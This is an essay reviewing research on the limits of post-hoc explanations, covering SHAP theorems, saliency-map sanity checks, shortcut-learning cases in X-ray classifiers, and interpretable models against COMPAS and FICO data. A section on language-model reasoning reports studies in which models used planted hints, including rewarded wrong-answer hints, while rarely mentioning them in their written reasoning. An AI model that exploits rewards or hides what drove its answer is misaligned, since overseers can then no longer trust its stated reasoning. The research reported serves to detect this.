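The proof works by changing the model far from the applicant. Suppose the lender has five equally common income bands instead of three, and the applicant in the middle band still wants to know what would happen if they moved one band up or down.

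| Model | Band -2 | Band -1 | Band 0 | Band 1 | Band 2 | Average | SHAP value of income, band 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 25 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 25 | 40 | 10 |
| E | 75 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 60 | -10 |

Models D and E treat this applicant identically within one band, but income's SHAP value is 10 in one model and -10 in the other. Changing the scores in the outermost bands could produce any other SHAP value. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that any model behaviour near an input can be paired with any attribution in this way, so the attribution alone does not reveal that behaviour.

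This limit does not apply to every method. The plain gradient, which is not complete, correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. SHAP can get this wrong because its values also depend on baseline cases far from the applicant.

The theorem concerns the worst model in the family, so SHAP could still be right about most models. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how often SHAP's attribution has the wrong sign in a very simple family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, with a suitable baseline, the sign is wrong for between a quarter and a half of these models.

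Their remedy is to state the question exactly and then run the model on inputs that answer it. In the three-band example, one extra run with the income band changed to 1 separates all three models. Finding out whether a model responds to a feature anywhere in a range takes more runs. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, the feature moves by up to $\delta$, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ in the output. Then $n$ runs at random points never raise a false alarm, and

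$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A computer can do that easily, but only if its user has access to the model.

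### When an explanation rules anything out

A less demanding requirement is that an explanation reveal something about the model that the output alone does not. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the family of models that the recipient considers possible. Knowing the output for their own case $x_0$ narrows this family to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the models that produce that output. The explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the models in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ that would also have received the same explanation.

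Now draw a random sample $S$ of other cases and list every combination of outputs that the models in each set could give on $S$. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

In words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out at least one combination of outputs on the sample.

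This is a weak requirement, and the SHAP value in the three-band example meets it. An applicant who knows that the score is 50 and the SHAP value is 0 can infer that the scores in the other two bands average 50. That rules out scores of 40 and 70 in those bands but leaves models A, B and C possible. So an explanation can be informative without answering the applicant's question, and Günther and colleagues say that informativeness is necessary but far from sufficient.

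They proved that several popular methods fail even this test when the family of models can be arbitrarily complex. One of these methods, anchors, explains an output by giving a rule, such as "income below £20,000 and debt above £5,000", and the percentage of cases meeting the rule that get the same output.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness; all polynomials | Functions with limits on both steepness and how fast the slope changes; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
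| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees up to a fixed depth; trees of any depth, if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; functions of limited steepness, if the recipient also gets the score at the counterfactual |
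| Nearest counterfactual | None of the families they tested | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

The negative proofs all rely on the freedom to alter a function locally. If nothing limits how abruptly a function can change, someone can give it the required gradient by altering it in a tiny region around the applicant, without affecting its outputs on the sample. A deep tree offers similar freedom because it can have leaves too small to affect the applicant's SHAP values. But a tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so on a large enough sample it doesn't have enough leaves for this, and the explanation begins to rule out possibilities.

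One of the main attractions of counterfactuals is that anyone with access to the model can check them, but the result for counterfactuals limits what that check can show. Suppose a lender truthfully tells an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. If the model could be any function, it might still refuse the same applicant with an income of £46,000. The nearest counterfactual is more useful because it implies that every application closer to the original would also be refused. But the programs used in practice to search for counterfactuals are not guaranteed to find the nearest one.

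Collecting more explanations does not help in the unrestricted families. For every negative result in the table, Günther and colleagues proved that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative. For anchors, this result also assumes that the rules do not overlap.

Their standard is strict, however, because it counts only possibilities that the recipient can exclude with certainty. If the model could be any function, then by that standard its outputs on 1,000 random applicants provide no information about its output for the next one. Those outputs still allow a good estimate of how often the model makes mistakes. Explanations might support probable conclusions in the same way, but Günther and colleagues leave that question for future work.

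They summarise their results in an informal conjecture that local explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple. Simplicity in the theorems differs from interpretability, so the conjecture is not as close as it sounds to Rudin's position, even though a simple model might not need a separate explanation. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves, too many for anyone to read, yet SHAP is still informative for trees of that depth. Conversely, an additive model can be easy to plot one feature at a time, but SHAP is uninformative if the model's curves can be arbitrarily jagged.

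The positive results can also be weaker than they look. The proof for trees uses samples with about as many cases as the tree can have leaves. For a tree of depth 20, SHAP might therefore exclude nothing until the sample has about a million cases.

### A limit on explanations of every kind

The theorems so far concern particular types of explanation. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, placed no restriction on the form an explanation takes, but required it to be completely faithful, meaning that a program could work out the model's behaviour from the explanation alone. They proved that, apart from small logarithmic terms,

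$$\text{prediction error} + \text{length of explanation} \ge \mathbb{E}\,[\,C(Y \mid X)\,]$$

The error is the expected logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output $Y$ from the input $X$. If the task is complex and the model performs well, a completely faithful explanation must be long, and people cannot take in very long ones. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations are incomplete.

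The inequality also applies to interpretable models. A model short enough to read is its own complete explanation, so it must perform badly on any task where the right-hand side is large. This is an obstacle for systems that write text or produce images, but hardly one for loan decisions, where the output is a single yes or no and a very short program can print either. The theorem therefore does not justify lenders' use of opaque models.

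Other limits come from the data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. If income and debt carry nearly the same information, one model may rely on income and another, equally accurate, on debt. A faithful ranking may then change when a lender retrains its model, even though the new model is just as accurate.

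### Whether deployed models are arbitrary

One objection to these theorems is that developers don't deploy arbitrary functions. They train models on real data, usually with limits on complexity, so the strange models in the proofs may never occur in practice.

The best support for this reply comes from Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, who tried to rebuild models from their explanations. They trained four kinds of opaque model on 13 real datasets and computed SHAP values for many training cases. For each feature, they averaged the SHAP values within narrow ranges of the feature's values to draw a curve, then added up the curves to predict the model's output on new cases. The rebuilt predictors had an average $R^2$ of 0.798, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than always guessing the average output. Shuffling the values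 along each curve lowered the average $R^2$ to -0.416, so the match depended on what the explanations contained.

The rebuilt predictors also predicted the real outcomes well. On tasks with two possible outcomes, they scored 0.895 for ranking accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.917 for the opaque models. Because they only add up separate curves, they missed interactions between features. Selbæk and Hammer also fitted an additive model directly to the outcomes, without using any explanations, and it scored 0.900. This supports Rudin's suggestion of trying an interpretable model first.

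Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether SHAP or Integrated Gradients revealed which direction to move a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it, within 10% of the feature's range. Both methods were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

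Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how they used SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues read each attribution by itself, as a loan applicant would, while Selbæk and Hammer combined attributions from many cases, as a developer could. In the three-band example, the SHAP values for the low, middle and high bands are -10, 0 and 10 under model B, and all 0 under model A. A developer who plots all three can tell the models apart, but an applicant who gets only the middle value cannot. The reply is therefore stronger for people who check models than for those who receive a single decision.

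Knowing that a model obeys the right constraint can help. For a smooth model, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that attributions meeting three common conditions equal the gradient multiplied by the input, plus an error that shrinks as the model gets closer to linear. But Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem still applies to complete and linear methods if the only constraint is a limit on the model's steepness. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even on very simple functions if a single group of features is correlated. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead of individual ones.

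Extra runs of the model can also restore information. Many scientists average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and drop the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model in which a feature's SHAP value is zero for every real case even though the output depends on that feature. They also proved that the practice is safe if the user first shuffles each column of the data separately and then computes the SHAP values on the shuffled cases. A small average then means that the feature has little effect. This guarantee helps a developer decide which features to drop, but it does not show an applicant what to change.

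*The Query Channel* (2026) treats explanation methods that hide parts of an input as a communication channel with limited capacity. If the user wants more detail than the queries can carry, no method can reliably recover it from the model's answers, even with unlimited computing power.

Running the queries also requires access to the model, and rejected applicants have only their letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether such applicants could pool their decisions to check explanations that are meant to hold for a region of similar cases. Checking one requires several real cases inside its region, so the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the population in the smallest region.

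Rules that cover many people are practical to check, at least in tables with few features. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which any linear explanation either misdescribes at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that coverage is less than one case in a billion. The analysis does not apply to SHAP, because SHAP values do not define a region. They conclude that checking explanations of complex models will require a third party with more access to the model.

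Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that an auditor who sees only a model's inputs and outputs may find evidence of unfairness but cannot certify that the model's reasoning is fair.

No theorem of this kind can establish how often explanations mislead people in practice. A proof that some model in a family would produce a misleading explanation does not show how many banks or hospitals use a model like it. Günther and colleagues themselves say that explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where a developer can test a suspicion before acting on it. The proofs also do not confirm or refute Rudin's forecast about what institutions do with explanations.

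## Tests of explanation methods on models with known faults

Nobody knows exactly what an opaque model relies on, so there is usually nothing to check an explanation against. Researchers can address this by deliberately giving a model a known fault. For example, they might paste a hospital's tag onto every X-ray in one class, train a network on the altered images, and confirm that adding the tag to other X-rays changes the network's answer. An explanation that doesn't point to the tag has missed the fault.

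Researchers can also use explanations to look for faults in an ordinary model, then test what they find by changing the input. This can show that explanations expose real faults, but it can't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many faults were missed. Researchers can measure a rate by planting the faults themselves, though a pasted tag may be easier to spot than a flaw in a hospital's own records.

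### Saliency maps that ignore the model

An explanation that doesn't depend on a model can't reveal the model's faults. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests for this dependence. One replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the saliency maps before and after. Random weights destroy everything the network learned, so a map that stays the same was not showing any of it. The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. The new network's maps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels.

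The tests used networks that classify photographs, handwritten digits and clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided BackProp, which computes the gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed, and so did a hybrid of Guided BackProp and Grad-CAM. Their maps looked sharp and convincing but hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

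After several of the model's layers were given random weights, the signs of the Integrated Gradients attributions no longer bore any relation to the original ones. But the bird from the original photograph was still visible in the map, so someone judging by eye would probably have accepted it.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could have caused these failures. If a picture contains a single centred object, an untrained network may respond mostly to that object. A correct map of the trained network would mark it too, so the two maps would match even if the method works. So they built tasks in which the network had to ignore something visible. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps marked the espresso,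 while the untrained network's maps marked both. This held for both Guided BackProp and plain gradients.

Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, because a map can pass by changing when the model changes, even if it marks the wrong region. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the check to a new image classifier and takes the low similarity between maps as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which is more than the check can establish. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 23.5% said they had either not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

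### Looking for a planted tag

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults in networks that estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a cue (a hospital's tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to images from other classes switched its prediction to the cued class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

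For images with the tag, the researchers compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A similarity score of 1 means the maps are identical, and unrelated images score well below 0.1. SmoothGrad, one of the four methods, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Task | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
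| Hand X-rays | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays | Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee X-rays | Ignores the tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | Ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they marked it almost as strongly when the network didn't. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the marking was slightly stronger when the network didn't rely on the tag. An engineer who saw the tag marked would therefore have learned little about whether her network relied on it. With the blurred background, every method did poorly even though the researchers knew where to look.

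An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it, where no map can mark it. She could then notice the fault only if the maps looked odd in some other way. On untagged images, three of the four methods produced noticeably different maps for the faulty and normal networks, with similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42. That difference would not help her much, because she has only one network and nothing in its maps would lead her to think of a tag.

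Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines by supplying examples, such as images with the tag. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those cues, but it missed the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, the results did not reveal the tag. They also tried a method that lists the training images that most influenced a prediction, which helped only if the user started from an image that contained the cue. In a linked study of 200 people, participants who did not know about the cue never clearly rejected a faulty model, whichever explanation they saw.

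*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation on the same scale and argues that some kinds may be able to detect cues that nobody suspected.

### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

Doctors are likely to read a heat map over a scan as showing where the disease is. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested how well seven saliency methods locate disease. They trained networks to detect ten conditions on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each abnormality to provide a reference, and three others drew their own outlines to show how closely radiologists agree.

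The best combination of method and network, which used Grad-CAM, overlapped with the reference 26.6% less than the second group of radiologists did. Its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point those radiologists picked. Its overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Grad-CAM did worst on abnormalities that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

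A poor score may mean that the map misrepresents a network that relies on the right part of the image, or that the map correctly shows the network relying on another part. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know which. For example, the network detected medical devices such as tubes and wires very well, scoring 0.969 for ranking accuracy, but the map's brightest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The network may have relied on other signs of a seriously ill patient, or Grad-CAM's coarse grid may be unsuited to thin tubes. This illustrates Rudin's complaint that a developer who adds an explanation to an opaque model must troubleshoot two models instead of one.

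Scoring methods by their agreement with radiologists can also favor the wrong one. If a network relies on a hospital tag, a faithful map will mark the tag and score badly, while a map that always covers the lungs will score well. Scores can be high on some tasks. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM's average overlap with radiologists' markings was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its brightest point hit the lesion 91% of the time. Most of the lesions it missed were faint or under 3 mm across.

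### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

Researchers can compare explanation methods with each other even when they have no known fault or radiologist's outline to check them against. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to models trained on court records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen methods disagree. One had seen two explanations disagree about whether a past bankruptcy counted towards or against the same loan refusal.

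| Data | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS records, seven features | Rankings of all the features by a neural network's explanations | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave partly reversed rankings for several people |
| News articles | The 11 most important words | For most pairs, under 10% of the words matched in both identity and position |
| Photographs, divided into patches | LIME and SHAP | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
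| Photographs, pixel by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Disagreement tended to be worse for data with more features, and Krishna and colleagues suggest it may also grow with model complexity.

Some of this disagreement occurs because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad and consistently disagreed with Integrated Gradients, which agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients can both be correct, because a gradient measures the effect of a small change and Integrated Gradients makes a comparison with a baseline. But a data scientist who wants to know whether bankruptcy hurt an applicant can still choose the wrong explanation without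 realising it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. People would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, although two methods can agree and both miss the same fault. A company can also arrange for explanations to hide a model's bias.

The research organisation FinRegLab, with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University, tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source methods, on models that predict loan default (*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2022). To check the reasons a tool gave for a refusal, they changed the features it had named and measured how far the predicted risk fell. Some tools reliably found features that mattered, for complex models as well as simple ones, but quality varied and no tool was best for every purpose.

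A tool can pass that test without helping applicants decide what to change. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) gave people SHAP values for an imaginary loan refusal. They were hardly better at choosing a helpful change than people who got no explanation.

### Faults that explanations helped to find

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers that were both good at recognising horses. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes a model's output back through its layers to give each pixel a share, which can be shown as a heat map. The heat map for a neural network marked the horse and rider. For an older type of classifier, it mostly marked the lower left corner, where a line of text named the photograph's source.

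About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag. Nobody had noticed, because people seldom look through all 9,963 images. The researchers tested their suspicion by editing some pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's evidence for "horse" but barely affected the neural network. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's output from "car" to "horse".

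Researchers call a model like this a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans read the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

The neural network also had a fault. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the borders to make each picture square, which in aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue sky. Changing this padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues were specialists looking for faults, and their heat maps could show this one, but they missed it when they inspected maps for all twenty classes by eye, one at a time. They found it only after using a program to group similar heat maps, which showed that the network had several distinct ways of recognising an aeroplane.

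DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a type of neural network that other researchers had reported as highly accurate. These networks were usually trained on COVID-19 X-rays from one source and X-rays of healthy or otherwise ill patients from another, so they could use any difference between the sources as a sign of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals, where their predictive performance fell by half. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team looked for specific shortcuts after seeing this drop.

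Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted arrows, image edges and the letters that label the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive and positive ones as negative, which produces something like a counterfactual explanation. The lungs changed in the redrawn images, as a radiologist would expect, but the side markers often changed too.

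To test whether the markers affected the predictions, the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative X-rays. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, so the networks were using the patient's position.

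Tests at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there, as in the asthma example. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and either might correlate with COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that hospitals need explanations as well as external tests before deploying such a model.

Heat maps are harder to interpret when nobody tests whether the model uses the regions they mark. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, heat maps marked annotations and heart monitor wires as well as the lungs, "possibly representing reliance" on shortcuts. Clinicians who reviewed 100 heat maps for *PulmoX-Net*, another chest X-ray classifier, saw attention to artefacts in 9% of them, even though the network had classified all 100 images correctly. Either finding could be a false alarm,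 because saliency maps often mark a tag that a network ignores.

### How the pneumonia fault came to light

The network that Rudin described as using the word "portable" comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). She wrote that even an explained model would have exposed the problem, but the researchers did not find it by explaining the pneumonia network.

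Researchers trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. On new images from the same two sources, the network scored 0.931 for ranking accuracy, the chance that it rates a random image with pneumonia above a random one without. Ranking those images only by which source they came from would have scored 0.861. On images from Indiana, the network scored 0.815.

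Zech and colleagues next trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The heat maps in the paper explain this second network, and they marked a metal token that technicians place beside the patient. But the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 squares each, any one of about 36 squares, on average, was enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A cue spread across most of an image doesn't show up as a suspicious bright spot, and covering the token would not have removed it.

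They then trained pneumonia networks on samples that differed only in how common the disease was at each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate in the training images | Ranking accuracy, same two hospitals | Ranking accuracy, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital predicted the disease more strongly, the networks did better at the original hospitals and tended to do worse in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, and it doesn't depend on any post-hoc explanation.

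Zech and colleagues discuss the portable scanners in connection with another network, which distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error. They later learned that the two departments used different makes of scanner, and that the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text. They write that these differences "only became apparent to us after manual image review". They say only that a pneumonia network "could potentially" learn to treat portable scans as a sign of disease. Rudin's concession therefore gives explanations more credit than they deserve in this case.

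### The reasons language models give

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Moshkovitz and colleagues count this reasoning among post-hoc explanations. The model itself produces it, unlike a LIME explanation or a saliency map. Researchers can test it in much the same way, by planting a cue and checking whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

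In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Simple hints may exaggerate the problem, because a model can use one without reasoning about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through a hint to benefit from it, its written reasoning almost always showed that work.

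In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in models without planting faults in them. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate of these answer pairs ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This measure detects only biases that lead a model to contradict itself, so a low rate doesn't rule out other biases.

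AI companies have since released several generations of models, and these percentages may not hold for them. Developers can still check a model the same way, by removing the hint, asking again and seeing whether the answer changes, while someone who asks the question only once sees just a fluent argument.

### One heat map or a series of tests

In the image studies that found real faults, explanations helped to narrow the search, and an experiment supplied the proof.

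| Fault | What raised the suspicion | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Horse classifier used a source tag | A heat map that marked the corner of the picture | Removing the tag, and adding it to a car |
| Aeroplane classifier used padding | A program that grouped similar heat maps | Changing the padding |
| COVID-19 networks used side markers | A fall in accuracy at other hospitals, then heat maps | Swapping the markers |
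| Pneumonia networks used the hospital | A fall in accuracy elsewhere, and a network that could identify the hospital | Varying how common pneumonia was at each hospital |

Developers can do all of this because they have the model, the training data and thousands of images. A false alarm wastes little more than an afternoon of their time. If a heat map wrongly suggests that a network uses a tag, they can cover the tag and see that the network's answer stays the same. Pooling explanations also helps, as it did with the aeroplanes.

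A doctor with one heat map usually can't do any of these things. If the map marks a side marker, she can't tell whether the network used it. A map that covers the lungs doesn't rule out that the network also used cues spread across the whole image.

Rudin's claim that explanations misdescribe models is therefore much stronger for people who receive a single explanation than for developers who use explanations to decide what to test next. A hospital considering an opaque model would learn more from asking the seller for the results of experiments like the marker swap on the hospital's own scans than from seeing a heat map beside every image.

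## Whether interpretable models predict as well

Accepting a poor explanation of an opaque model can keep an interpretable model out of use only if an adequate interpretable model exists. Rudin argued in 2018 that one usually exists for decisions based on tables of meaningful facts, such as age, income or past arrests. She wrote that complicated and simple methods often perform about equally once analysts have prepared such data well.

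### Three rules against COMPAS

Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

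The list comes from CORELS, a program that Elaine Angelino and colleagues, including Rudin, presented in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017). CORELS looks for the rule list $d$ with the lowest value of

$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda K$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong and $K$ is the number of rules before the final "otherwise". Here $\lambda$ was 0.005, so an extra rule goes in only if it cuts the error by at least half a percentage point. Later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones. If the first few rules already score worse than the best complete list so far, the program can discard every list that begins with them. This let it find the best possible list for these data in under a minute.

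Angelino and colleagues tested the rule lists on 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores before trial in 2013 and 2014. They counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of a new charge. Over ten rounds, each with a different tenth of the people held back for testing, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Both figures varied by almost two percentage points between rounds, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either is more accurate. "Equally accurate" therefore applies only to yes-or-no predictions in one county, and does not account for any information in the difference between a 5 and a 10.

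In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled these records. ProPublica left out people it could not follow for two years unless they had reoffended. This added 998 reoffenders and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes COMPAS's overall accuracy. But at the lower rate, predicting no new charge for anyone would be right almost 64% of the time, so a score that is right about 66% of the time adds little.

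Like COMPAS, the best rule lists wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones. None of these lists used race, even when the program could include it.

COMPAS is also a weak benchmark. Experts designed it around a questionnaire, without any standard machine learning method, so the result shows that secrecy did not improve accuracy in Broward County but provides little evidence about complicated models. For those, Rudin cites two other studies in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

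A short model leaves less room for data-entry errors than COMPAS, which needs more than 130 answers. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, as Rudin supposes, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a rule list that needs three facts. The Broward scores came from real forms, so such mistakes may have made COMPAS somewhat less accurate.

### Two comparisons on loan applications

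In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public contest for explainable models of credit risk. It supplied about 10,000 homeowners' applications for credit secured on their homes, with 23 facts about each. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, the organisers told them to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards. Her team submitted an interpretable one instead and won an award.

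*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the entry, which works like a scorecard. It divides each fact's possible values into ranges and gives each range a number of points. For example, an "external risk estimate" below 64 adds 1.799 points, and one of 81 or more subtracts 1.094. The model groups related facts into ten subscales, turns each subscale's points into a probability of default, and combines the ten probabilities in a weighted sum.

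The usual measure for such models is AUC (area under the curve), or ranking accuracy. For loans, AUC is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) compares its model with others, using both the original facts and the ranges.

| Model | AUC, original facts | AUC, facts divided into ranges |
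|---|---|---|
| The team's additive model | – | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees added together) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Best neural network | 0.764 | 0.800 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.744 | 0.757 |

Dividing the facts into ranges raised logistic regression's AUC by 0.030, which is more than the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost in either column. This supports Rudin's view that preparing the data carefully can matter more than the choice of method.

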